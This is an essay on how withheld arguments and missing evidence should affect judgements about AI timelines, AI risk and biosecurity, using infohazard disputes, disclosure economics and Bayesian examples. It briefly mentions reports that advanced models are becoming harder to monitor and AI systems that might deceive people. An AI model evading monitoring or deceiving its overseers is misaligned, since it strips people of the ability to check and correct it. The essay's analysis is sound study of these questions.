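A listener learns little from a hint of private reasons without knowing which side they support. People in the AI risk debate disagree about that. Some think the best arguments for danger can't be published, which would make the full case stronger than the published one. Others think that arguments hidden from critics tend to be bad, and that outsiders give them too much credit. Still others point out that sceptics also keep things back, and doubt that the missing material favours either side.

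Much of the dispute concerns timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Someone with short timelines expects it within years rather than decades.

### Arguments too useful to publish

Suppose Alice works on preventing biological attacks and avoids discussing the details in public, in case a terrorist group learns something. Someone who thinks her worries are overblown writes a post arguing that biological weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. Alice could refute the post by explaining, step by step, how to kill thousands of people. She would rather let the public believe something false, so readers see a sceptical argument that no expert has answered.

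The example comes from a 2019 dispute on LessWrong about whether AGI was near. Another participant pointed out that someone like Alice can't explain her silence either, because her grounds for thinking the topic dangerous probably depend on understanding the topic. Outsiders have to decide whether to trust her without hearing her reasons.

Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* is a real counterpart to the sceptical post. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away with a more reassuring picture than the one in the headlines. Biological weapons are hard to make. They are also bad weapons, because nobody can time or aim a virus, and an attacker who protects their own people first gives away the plan. Near-term AI may change this less than people think. A reader who knew a way around one of these obstacles would be in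 Alice's position.

Alice can still answer by publishing a measurement instead of a method. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting questions of the kind virologists learn to answer by working in a laboratory. AI models scored 45% on it, against 22% for top virologists working in their own specialities. Anyone can read those numbers without learning how to build a weapon. Hazard rules therefore remove the most specific rebuttals, but measurements like these still reveal some of what those rebuttals would have shown.

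The same pressure acts on arguments about timelines. Someone might expect AGI soon because two existing techniques seem likely to work well together, and saying so publicly makes an engineer more likely to try combining them. The announcement does more harm if the idea is right, so a researcher who feels sure of it has the most reason to keep quiet, while one who suspects it is wrong has little reason not to post it. The public therefore sees the ideas that researchers felt less sure about, which are also the worse ones if researchers are any good at judging their own ideas.

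People who can't give their real reasons may give other ones instead. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is a forum post by a biosecurity researcher about the costs of secrecy in that field. One commenter recommends arguing for each policy from the least hazardous justification that supports it. The commenter thinks the risk of natural pandemics is enough to justify most ideas for responding to a catastrophe, and the risk of accidental lab releases justifies many ideas for preventing one. Only a very small subset of the prevention ideas, in the commenter's view, require mentioning deliberate attacks with engineered germs. This is sensible advice for an advocate, but an outsider who reads the resulting policy papers will underestimate how much their authors worry about deliberate attacks.

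Sometimes the reasons that are safe to publish aren't enough to justify a measure. The post's example is a stockpile of powered respirators. Enough for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at a low price of $500 each, and the respirators last about five years. The author thinks that spending this much needs a strong argument that a pandemic could do irretrievable damage, and that making the argument requires describing new kinds of threat in detail, which people avoid doing. If the advocates' private case is good, someone who judges the stockpile on its public justification will undervalue it.

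*AGI in sight* (2023), by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives AGI a significant probability of arriving within five years. The staff wrote that they could say more, and that "things are worse than what is described in the post!" They also warned readers to treat them as biased because of where they worked. The reasons they gave for holding back were other people's expectations of privacy, norms of niceness, and legal trouble, since others could see Conjecture as a competitor. None of these reasons concerned dangerous technical detail. The remarks also came at the end of a passage about companies racing to build AGI, so what the staff left out was probably about how people and companies were behaving, and it may have added nothing to the argument that AGI was close.

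Someone who attended a private talk on AI in 2018 later recalled that the hosts, about two people, were senior advisers to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, or worked closely with it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that the risk was high. If the recollection is right, the public debate in 2018 was missing some well-informed opinion that AGI might come soon. But it is one person's memory of an event that nobody else can discuss, and taking a possibility seriously is weaker than believing it. The recollection also includes no argument for the hosts' view.

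A funder may not have published some work because it is unfinished, rather than because the funder is hiding it. Open Philanthropy's report on how fast AI might take off appeared two months after the release of ChatGPT, but a person who did engineering work for the report says that its basic model already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The following year was spent on new features, feedback and checks. This suggests that the funder was still working on the report, not waiting for the subject to become respectable.

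Those who think the public case is too weak can point out that AI advanced faster than many people expected. A participant in the 2019 dispute who had been sceptical of the hype wrote six years later that the boosters had been right in direction, and that AI in 2019 had been drastically underrated. But the boosters were speaking publicly in 2019, and some of the best evidence was public too. In 2020 an Open Philanthropy report forecast training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that of 2050 to cost $300 million. They could have made a better forecast from public information. If the public underestimates AI, it may be because people ignored the published case, not because evidence was withheld.

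### Arguments nobody can check

The people in the 2019 dispute who distrusted short timelines explained the secrecy differently. They argued that several groups gain from the belief that AGI is near, whether or not it is true. The belief helps technology companies attract money, and the sceptics pointed to a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, within ten years. Universities and think tanks benefit because they sell advice, which is valuable when a technology has great promise and great dangers. A belief that benefits its supporters ought to face hard questioning, but nobody can question the arguments for it if those supporters withhold them as too dangerous to share.

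This can happen without anyone lying. The sceptics compared it with a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it admits to themselves what it is. Charles Ponzi apparently started with a plausible idea for making money and may have been too committed to back out by the time he found that transaction costs made it impractical. Others in the dispute objected strongly to words like "scam" for what might be honest reports of biased reasoning. That complaint is fair as a matter of manners and perhaps ethics, but it doesn't help an outsider much, because critics can't find the mistakes in a secret argument, even a sincere one.

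Outsiders also readily imagine secrets that would explain what they see. The American government justified the Space Shuttle partly by saying that it would save money, but the figures did not support this. According to one participant, Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational and inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use. They built a copy to be ready when that use became known, but there was none. People who give poor public reasons for something may have better private ones, or they may have no others.

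The philosopher Thorstad has complained at length about secret reasons in biosecurity. His *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) challenges the views of Toby Ord, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3% over a century. Ord worries that as biological technology spreads, thousands or millions of times more people will be able to use it, making it more likely that one of them wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. When Thorstad began the biological part of this series, in July 2023, he wrote that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him exactly what the risk was supposed to be. He had asked high-ranking members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, including some who worked in biosecurity. They told him that the details were an information hazard. They also refused his suggestion that they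 take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation. One of them understood why he couldn't believe people who would not argue in detail for their views, and said they could accept that.

That last reply fits a sincere keeper of secrets, who accepts public disbelief for the sake of safety, but someone with a poor argument could give it just as easily. The refusal to involve an agency is more informative. Fear of spreading dangerous details explains why people would not confide in a philosopher who writes a blog, but it is a weaker explanation for keeping those details from officials whose job is to handle secrets. It still explains some of the refusal, because Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who complain that the cry of "Info hazard!" ends discussion by fiat, list state weapons programmes among the possible threats, and someone worried about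 those might not want to give any government ideas. The refusal is therefore evidence against the hidden arguments, but not very strong evidence.

Thorstad had no threat described to him, so he relied on the doubts of experts. Critics thought this was weak evidence. One noted that his claim about what most experts think rested at one point on a group of health researchers at King's College London, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. According to a comment under *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, superforecasters in a forecasting tournament put the risk of human extinction from engineered germs by 2100 at about a seventh of the risk from nuclear war, while specialists in the subjects put it at 1.8 times the risk from nuclear war. Perhaps the specialists knew something they couldn't publish. But people who find engineered germs frightening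 are also more likely to become specialists in them, which would produce the same difference.

Secrecy can also damage judgement within a field. The post on infohazard governance describes junior researchers who defer to senior ones without learning why the senior ones believe what they do. A biosecurity researcher quoted there had too often heard the question of whether people in the field were going to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. When most of a field has learned its conclusions this way, an outsider can infer very little about the underlying arguments from how many people accept the conclusions.

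Poor hidden arguments don't necessarily weaken the case for catastrophe, however. The published arguments still support it as much as they did before. Learning what is hidden can justify a lower estimate of the risk if it includes good reasons for reassurance, or if it turns out to be poor and readers had already given it credit, usually by trusting experts who had seen it. A reader who raised their estimate from 10% to 20% on a well-informed researcher's word should go most of the way back if the researcher's private reasons turn out to be worthless, but a reader who ignored the researcher has no such increase to reverse. The sceptics' complaint is therefore mainly a reason to rely less on expert opinions about AI risk when the experts say they can't explain them.

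### What sceptics keep back

*AGI in sight* asked readers with technical knowledge whether they truly believed that any major obstacles to AGI remained. It asked those who did to say so in the comments, without naming the obstacles.

Several people did as they were asked. One offered to bet that ten authors sampled from the main machine-learning conferences would supply more than ten well-defined obstacles that didn't entirely overlap, and warned against mistaking the post's view for a common one in the field. Another had worked in AI on and off since 1979, but had stopped because of worries about whether people could align such systems with human aims. This commenter knew of at least one obstacle and of no good work towards removing it, but had mixed feelings about keeping it secret. After someone else published a long article on the subject, the commenter saw no more point in secrecy and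 named the obstacle as agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals on one's own.

For a while, then, readers knew that someone had a reason to expect AGI later, but not what the reason was. Even the person who held it did not consider it very strong, and called the post mostly correct about short timelines. Another commenter agreed that there were obstacles but still expected AGI in about ten years, because the obstacles did not look hard enough to delay it by decades. One reader, whose median forecast was eight or nine years, did not comply. This reader called the claim about obstacles in *AGI in sight* absurdly far off the mark and discussed examples.

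A defender of the request argued that a sceptic who is wrong has no reason to speak, and one who is right would only speed things up by speaking. Under that rule, no sceptic would say anything specific in public, whatever they knew. Critics thought the request was unhealthy for that reason. They also saw good uses for a list of real obstacles, such as estimating how much time is left and what limits the first powerful systems will have.

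A sceptic who explains what language models lack could help AI companies improve them. The companies employ excellent researchers, have unpublished results, and have probably thought of most ideas posted on forums. But a laboratory can pursue only a few directions at once, and there may be dozens of plausible accounts of what its models lack. A well-argued post on why the missing piece is long-term memory, for instance, could draw attention to the right one. Even the bare claim that language models will never become AGI could be counterproductive for someone who wants AGI to come later. If it is true and the companies don't believe it, convincing them would lead them to look for something that works better.

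People who oppose rapid AI progress think the companies have made some mistake about AI. If they are right, they understand AI better than the companies do in at least one respect, and some of their ideas for improving it may be better too. This is a further reason for them to take their own ideas seriously, but it is weaker than it seems, because someone can be right about the dangers of a machine without knowing how to build a better one. It still gives sceptics with safety concerns a reason to keep quiet about the arguments they are most confident in.

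Biological risk has a version of this problem. A sceptical essay listed the obstacles to causing human extinction with an engineered germ, along with ways an attacker might overcome them, and a reader worried that it amounted to a to-do list. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* argues that some disasters would spare people in shelters or shelter-like places, which matters a great deal to anyone concerned about extinction. The post adds that this is hard to discuss openly because many people with biosecurity expertise believe the topic is too dangerous. Testing the argument properly would require asking which germs could reach people in a shelter, so a norm against asking makes it harder to raise one of the better objections to the claim that biological extinction is likely.

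Plenty of detailed scepticism gets published anyway. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is an open list of things that AI systems are said to lack. It includes continual learning, which would let a system keep learning after training, and learning from video, which is hard because a pixel carries far less meaning than a word. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued at length that language models were approaching a plateau. The post claims that models have nearly all the pieces they need to recognise a good idea, and that the remaining problem has looked easy to fix for several generations of models but isn't. Whether or not the forecast is right, the post made public what a sceptic thought was missing. Many people have clearly never heard of the rule against naming obstacles or don't accept it.

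Almost everyone in these arguments believes their own side is the one under pressure. In 2019, people who doubted short timelines saw incentives to exaggerate. Others replied that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew. On this account, short timelines sounded like hype, and scientists who wanted to look serious said AGI was a long way off. One critic argued more generally that someone could write an equally compelling essay about bias in favour of long timelines, or of either American political party, by listing the pressures on only one side. To show that a debate is biased one way, a writer has to estimate and compare the pressures on both sides.

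People can't judge this well from their own experience, because they remember what they and their friends decided not to say but don't see what their opponents held back. The pressure to stay quiet can also go unreported. A student who hopes to become a government policy analyst may avoid giving controversial opinions under their real name. Admitting that they hide their views would hurt their prospects in a similar way, so they keep quiet about that too.

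The direction of the bias depends on what share of its arguments each side withholds. If the public can read twelve detailed arguments that AGI is near and twelve that it is far, and each side has published half of its arguments, the full set is 24 against 24. If the near side withholds 60% of its arguments and the far side 20%, the full set is 30 against 15. Poor quality among the withheld arguments reduces this imbalance without reversing it. If all the published arguments have survived criticism but only a third of the withheld ones on each side would, the totals are 18 against 13. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates, but they show why finding a few silent people on each side is not enough to conclude that the withheld arguments balance out.

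### How soon, how dangerous, how controllable

Some of the disagreement about whether hidden arguments make the case stronger or weaker goes away once people say which question each argument addresses. "The risk" can mean how soon powerful AI will come, how much harm it could do if people failed to control it, or how likely they are to fail. The person who thinks that two techniques will fit together knows something about timing and perhaps nothing about the other two. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote that its advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, which bears on how likely people are to fail to control them.

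The hosts of the 2018 talk worried that listeners would learn from them that AI was important and coming soon, but not that it was dangerous. In that case their secret was mostly about timing, and its existence is not a separate reason to think that AI will be hard to control.

Evidence for shorter timelines can also make AI seem easier to control. A LessWrong commenter wrote that many people were reacting to an improvement in language models that they could see coming but would not discuss in public. The commenter's own timelines had become shorter, but the commenter had also become less worried about doom, because language models made it seem more likely that machines would work out what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone.

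A hidden argument that AI will arrive sooner can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on what it implies about control. Suppose a reader thinks that powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, that people would fail to control it 40% of the time, and that half of those failures would be catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If a hidden argument raises the chance of arrival to 80%, the total rises to 16%. But if whatever brings AI sooner also makes it easier to instruct, so that control fails only 20% of the time, the total falls to 8%. In that case, an insider who said only "AI is closer than you think" would be telling the truth, but would lead the reader to raise an estimate that should fall.

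Timing also affects the other questions indirectly, because a shorter wait leaves less time to prepare. This is one reason people's behaviour is a poor guide to their private forecasts. A safety researcher may think AGI probably won't come soon but still spend most of their effort on the possibility that it will, because in that case there is less time to do the work and fewer other people will have done it. An outsider who inferred from this effort that the researcher secretly believed in short timelines would be mistaken. According to someone who defended Open Philanthropy's record, its staff gave this kind of reason for the funder's choices, and many of them thought that early and dangerous scenarios were also the ones in which their money could do the most.

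Biosecurity experts may disagree less than they appear to for a similar reason. One reply to the doubts Thorstad collected was that a specialist can call a catastrophic attack extremely unlikely in the near term, and a funder can agree but still worry, because the funder cares about unlikely events and about later decades. Those concerns can explain why they reach different conclusions without any secret threat.

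### Finding the filter that dominates a claim

It makes more sense to judge claims one at a time than to ask whether the whole hidden case is stronger or weaker, because the missing material differs so much from one question to another. An outsider can take the following steps for any particular claim.

1. Restate the claim so that it concerns only timing, harm or control.
2. Imagine the most detailed argument for it and the most detailed argument against it, and ask what an attacker, an AI developer or a commercial rival could do with each.
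3. Ask who would be likely to hold each argument, and what they would gain or lose by publishing it.
4. Look for arguments of that kind which people have published in spite of the filter. If there are many on one side, the filter isn't removing much from that side.
5. Work out how far the existing estimate already relies on the opinions of people who know the missing arguments.

The table applies these steps to some common claims. The last column is a judgement about which way the published arguments on each claim are likely to mislead.

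| Claim | Question | Filter that probably dominates | Likely effect on the published arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons are too hard to make, even with help from AI | Harm | Information hazard rules, which stop experts from describing ways round the obstacles | Too reassuring |
| AGI is far off, because today's systems lack something important | Timing | Information hazard rules and commercial secrecy, which affect both the claim and the replies | No clear direction |
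| Companies can monitor their newest models | Control | Employment terms and commercial secrecy, which discourage staff from reporting problems | Too reassuring |
| AGI is near, for reasons that insiders can't share | Timing | Whatever stops critics from seeing the reasons, including the possibility that there are none | Too alarming for readers who have deferred to the insiders |

The biological claim is the hardest of these to judge, because a detailed argument on either side could help an attacker. A sceptic who lists every step that goes wrong gives an attacker a list of problems to solve. An expert who disagrees would have to explain how to solve them, which is more dangerous, so that expert has more reason to keep quiet. The published record fits this. Olvera could report in general terms why such weapons are difficult and unattractive, whereas the public reply consists largely of test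 scores. On balance, the unpublished arguments probably make biological attacks look somewhat easier than the published ones do. A reader who has relied only on published arguments should therefore raise their estimate a little, but one who has adopted a biosecurity expert's figure should not, because the expert already knew the unpublished arguments when choosing it.

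## Reading silence and missing evidence

An expert who knows a way around the obstacles to building a biological weapon will probably keep quiet about it. An expert who has looked for a way and failed may also have nothing to report. An outsider sees the same silence in both cases, but can still learn from it if one expert was more likely to speak than the other.

### When silence is evidence

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence seems to have begun in a Victorian argument about boulders. Geologists had found rocks in England that did not belong there, and most thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. He objected that there was no sign of the ridge of debris a glacier leaves where it stops. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard answered with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.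 Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that Bell broke the rule two years later by arguing that the sea had never covered the land, because it would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had turned up. The two positions are compatible, since a single ridge is much easier to miss than traces all over a country.

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out the logic in 2009. Let s be the chance that we would have seen evidence for a claim by now if the claim is true, and f the chance that we would have seen it if the claim is false. Seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/(1 − f). If s is larger than f, the ratio is below 1, so silence counts at least slightly against the claim. When s is 1% and f is zero, the ratio is 0.99, and Sober thinks it is usually harmless to ignore so small a difference. When s is 90% and f is still zero, the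 ratio is 0.1, and a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance should lower that to about 2%.

The hard part is estimating s. For us to see a piece of evidence, it has to exist, someone has to find it, and the finder has to publish it. Multiplying the three chances gives s, so if any one of them is very low, silence is almost worthless as evidence. For example, biologists long believed that a fish called the coelacanth had died out in the Cretaceous, because nobody had found later fossils. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa.

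The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) takes its title from an everyday form of the same reasoning, and his related work sets out when people can rely on it. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains his conditions with the case of Victoria, who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She is right to dismiss the rumour because newspapers exist that would report a war, they reliably find out about wars, they have had time to publish, they have not reported one, and she would have come across the story if they had. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) combine the first three conditions into one, called coverage. They argue that where coverage is good enough, lacking adequate evidence for a claim gives a person adequate evidence that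 it is false.

The same paper on racial injustice describes a case in which coverage fails. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no good reason. Jim thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported this if it were happening, so he rejects the claim, although it is true. The newspaper may cover baseball and local elections very well, but Jim wrongly assumes that it covers police misconduct equally well, and nothing in it would alert him to the gap.

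### Two arguments from silence about AI

Some sceptics say that if there were a sound argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, we would have seen it by now. Many arguments for this are public, so the sceptics must mean one good enough to convince a careful critic. Such an argument might not exist even if a catastrophe were likely, because nobody may be able to show the danger in advance if it depends on how a future system turns out. Plenty of able people have looked for such an argument, but some of the evidence concerns unreleased models that few of them can examine.

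Whether someone who finds an argument would publish it depends on the subject. An argument that people will fail to control advanced AI usually contains no instructions for building it, and whoever thinks of one generally wants others to read it. An argument that AGI is close, or that AI makes biological attacks easy, is more likely to contain something its holder wants to keep secret. The sceptic's inference is therefore strongest when it concerns control and when someone could make the missing argument without access to a company's models. Even then, the sceptic needs to have read the literature and be able to recognise a sound argument.

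Suppose that a convincing argument would exist 60% of the time if the risk were high, that someone would have found it 80% of the time, and that the finder would have published it half the time. Then s is 24%. If no such argument could appear when the risk is low, a reader who put the probability of high risk at 20% would lower it to 16% after finding no published argument. The drop is smaller if clever people sometimes produce convincing arguments for false claims.

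People who worry about AI also argue from silence that if companies could show their systems to be safe, they would have done so. There is good reason to think companies would publish such proof, because it would attract customers and make dealing with regulators easier. A company might withhold the details of a safeguard because a rival could copy it or an attacker could learn how to get round it. But the company could usually let outside examiners check those details and publish their verdict.

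Inferring danger from the lack of a published safety proof is weak because a system can be safe without anyone knowing how to demonstrate it. Take 1,000 hypothetical systems, of which 200 are dangerous. Suppose companies can demonstrate safety for 240 of the 800 safe ones (30%) and publish 90% of those demonstrations. That leaves 784 systems with no published demonstration. For 760 of them, or 97%, the company couldn't have produced one. Only 200 of the 784, or 26%, are dangerous, compared with 20% of all the systems. The silence is therefore very good evidence that companies cannot demonstrate safety, but rather poor evidence of danger. The 97% is enough for someone who thinks companies should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, but someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe has to use the 26%.

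### Unravelling

Economists have an argument for reading silence much more harshly than this. It appeared in 1981 in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and in a paper by Paul Milgrom. Both considered sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it, but don't have to. They argued that nearly all of these sellers, including the mediocre ones, would disclose their quality. Buyers come to treat silence as the worst news, so everyone with better news discloses it, in a process now called unravelling.

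Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the process with students' grades. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and employers can see a student's average only if the student shows it to them. At first, only students with at least 3.8 do so. Employers then assume that each silent student has the silent group's average, which is 2.9. This underrates a student with 3.7, who therefore decides to show the grade, as does everyone else above 2.9. The silent group now runs from 2.0 to 2.9, and employers put its average at 2.45. Everyone above 2.45 then shows their grades, which lowers the silent group's average to about 2.23, and so on.

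The process stops only at the lowest grade, 2.0. If the best silent student has grade T, the average of the silent group is (2 + T)/2. This is below T unless T is 2, so any student at the top of the group with a grade above 2.0 gains by revealing it. In the end, every student above 2.0 shows a grade, and employers correctly read silence as 2.0. This doesn't require anyone to be honest or to want employers to be well informed.

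For AI, the argument would mean that a company that withholds its safety results has the worst results in the industry, because a company with the second-worst results would have published them to avoid that conclusion. This holds only if outsiders know the company has results, the company can prove them without giving anything up, everyone agrees which results are better, and outsiders draw the right inference. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI, and economists have studied what happens when they do.

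### Nothing to disclose

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye wanted to know why managers withhold information that would be harmless to reveal. In the model that Smith takes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed too.

In the grades example, if half the students have lost their transcripts, and the losses are unrelated to grades, employers will end up assuming that a silent student has a grade of about 2.83. The silent group then consists of the students who lost their transcripts, who average 3.0, and those who kept them but have grades below 2.83, who average about 2.41. The whole group averages about 2.83, so no silent student who still has a transcript would gain by showing it. If only a fifth of the students have lost their transcripts, employers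 will assume a grade of about 2.62. Silence still suggests a below-average grade, because all the students with low grades are silent, but it no longer implies the lowest possible grade.

Smith thinks the model suits drug companies running clinical trials, because investors do not know when results will arrive. It also suits AI companies when outsiders don't know whether a company has run a particular test. But a company can choose not to test, whereas transcripts are lost by accident. Economists have noted that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand to see it later. A company that suspected its model would do badly might skip the test for the same reason. In that case, even companies that really had no results to disclose would tend to be the ones with reason to worry.

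### When disclosure costs something

Suppose instead that every student still has a transcript but has to pay to send it. Smith covers this case using a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. If paying the fee is as bad for a student as being rated 0.3 grade points lower by an employer, only students above 2.6 send their transcripts. The rest average 2.3, which is also what a student with 2.6 would be left with after subtracting the fee. If the fee is equivalent to a full grade point, nobody sends a transcript, and an employer can only assume that each student is average.

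An information hazard is a cost of this kind. In Smith's example the cost is the same for everyone, though he notes that critics of the model often ask why it should not depend on the news. With AI, it does depend on the news. A company that finds its model useless to a would-be bioweapon maker can say so at little risk, while a company whose model gives real help cannot safely describe that help. So fear of helping attackers poorly explains why a reassuring result is missing, unless the result would reveal how the safeguards work.

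Among researchers who want to persuade people of the danger, the person with the strongest evidence often has the most reason to stay silent, because that evidence is often the most hazardous to publish. Yet unravelling begins only when that person speaks. The middling evidence of danger that the public sees may therefore come from people who hold much better evidence or from people who have nothing better. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer with a similar result. In that model, good news about a firm can provoke someone else into an action that harms the firm, and the firm sometimes discloses only moderate news.

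People can also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns, who may not know whether voters would rather see a high income, which shows success, or a low one, which excuses a small tax bill. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop unravelling, because the politician could still work out which returns would do best on average. But if the politician also dislikes risk, saying nothing is safer than disclosing a very high or very low income. Bond and Zeng predict that people will disclose moderate news and withhold extreme news. They cite research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely.

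A model that can do most of an AI researcher's job would excite some investors and alarm many regulators. So an AI company that keeps quiet about such a model's abilities may have found them much greater than expected, or much smaller, and an outsider can't tell which from the silence alone.

Even a company with good news may worry about setting a precedent. If it publishes a flattering safety score for this year's model, people will ask for next year's, and it will have to explain itself if it doesn't publish one. Companies also sometimes volunteer bad news, which the simple model does not predict. Smith suggests that managers do this to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits.

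### Do people read silence correctly?

Unravelling also needs an audience that is suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The figures here are from the 2018 revision of the working paper. The main sessions had 324 participants, who played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

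In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and about 81% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When receivers got no feedback between rounds, the hidden numbers averaged about 1.8, but receivers guessed about 2.3 on average. Senders with a 2 therefore did better by hiding it, because receivers guessed higher than they would have if told the truth.

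Receivers seem to have gone wrong because they underestimated how often senders reported their numbers. Without feedback, they thought senders reported about 27% of the 2s, but the real figure was about 42%. If senders hide most of their 2s and a fair number of their 3s, silence isn't such bad news. Many participants made this mistake even though they had played as senders themselves. Multiplying the stakes by ten didn't noticeably help in the group that tried it, and neither did showing people how often everyone had reported each number.

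Feedback did help. In a group whose players learned the true number after every round, the receivers' average guess after silence was 1.50 in the last 15 rounds, against a true average of 1.46. Readers of AI news, by contrast, may wait years to learn what a company held back, and often they never learn it.

We can't conclude from this experiment that the public is too trusting of silent AI companies. The receivers knew that the sender had a number and could reveal it for free, which left very few innocent explanations for silence. Outsiders rarely know either thing about an AI company. The experiment shows that people can misjudge silence even in a very simple game. It also shows that the textbook answer can be wrong, because the right guess depends on how often people actually withhold each kind of news. A receiver who had always guessed 1, as in the theory, would have guessed too low on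 average, because real senders hid some 2s and 3s.

### A test result that never appears

A company is about to release a model, and outsiders know it has tested the model for a dangerous ability. They initially put the chance of a dangerous result at 30%. From experience, they think the company publishes 80% of safe results and 20% of dangerous ones. The company then releases the model and publishes nothing about the test.

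In 1,000 such cases, 300 results are dangerous and 700 are good. The company publishes 60 of the dangerous results and 560 of the good ones, which leaves 240 dangerous and 140 good results unpublished. The chance that an unpublished result is dangerous is therefore 240 out of 380, or 63%, up from 30% before the silence is taken into account. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 4 here, since it follows 80% of the dangerous results but only 20% of the good ones.

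Now suppose that the company has a rule, unrelated to how tests turn out, that blocks half of the results it would have published. Perhaps its lawyers are slow, or it has stopped publishing anything about one line of products. The company now publishes only 30 of the dangerous results and 280 of the good ones. That leaves 270 dangerous results and 420 good ones unpublished, so the chance that an unpublished result is dangerous is only 39%. The company's attitude to bad news hasn't changed, but silence is now so common that it is only weak evidence of a dangerous result.

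Other rules have quite different effects, even when they also block half of something:

| What the extra rule blocks | Dangerous results kept silent | Good results kept silent | Chance that a silent result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Half of everything the company would have published | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Half of the dangerous results it would have published | 270 | 140 | 66% |
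| Half of the good results it would have published | 240 | 420 | 36% |

A rule against publishing dangerous details belongs in the third row if it blocks whole results. It makes silence slightly more worrying because it removes a few more of the bad results and none of the good ones. Such a rule explains why a company would not publish a bad result, but it gives outsiders little reason to think the result was good. Commercial secrecy about safeguards that work belongs in the last row. The 39% also applies if there is no rule but outsiders think the company runs the test only half the time, for reasons unconnected with the result. In that case, it is the chance that the model is dangerous, whether or not anyone has tested it.

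The calculation assumes the company has had time to publish. If it normally spreads publication evenly over the year after a test, after three months it will have published only 20% of the good results and 5% of the bad ones. Silence at that point raises the chance of a dangerous result from 30% to just 34%.

An outsider can sometimes tell from neighbouring cases whether a general rule explains missing evidence. Brewer describes a dispute among geologists about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Some rocks that form only in such movement, according to one view, are missing from a long stretch of the geological record. The geologist Robert Stern argues that erosion cannot explain the gap, because evidence of plate movement survives from before and after it. Similarly, if a company published a certain test for the models it released in spring and winter but not for the one it released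 in summer, a general policy of secrecy probably isn't the reason. Stern has to assume that nothing unusual destroyed rocks during the gap, and the outsider has to check that the company didn't have a different policy that summer.

### Faint praise

A company that publishes something weak can lead an outsider to the same conclusion as one that publishes nothing. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn studied this in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013). The title refers to an imagined academic reference that praises a candidate's manners and timekeeping. Both are good qualities, but someone hiring a mathematician will think less of James after reading it. Harris, Corner and Hahn explain this as an argument from silence. A referee who knew James well and wanted to help him would have mentioned his mathematics if there were anything good to say. If the referee had met James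 only once, the same words would not count against him.

The effect can be strong enough that a reassuring fact should make a reader more worried. Suppose that every safe model refuses an obviously harmful request, and that 70% of dangerous models do too. If an independent tester reports a refusal, a reader who thought the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to about 15%. If the company reports it instead, the reader should also consider that the company would have reported stronger evidence of safety if it had any. Suppose companies have such evidence for 60% of safe models and, misleadingly, for 10% of dangerous ones, so that they report only the refusal for 40% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A reader who hears only about the refusal should then raise the estimate from 20% to 27%.

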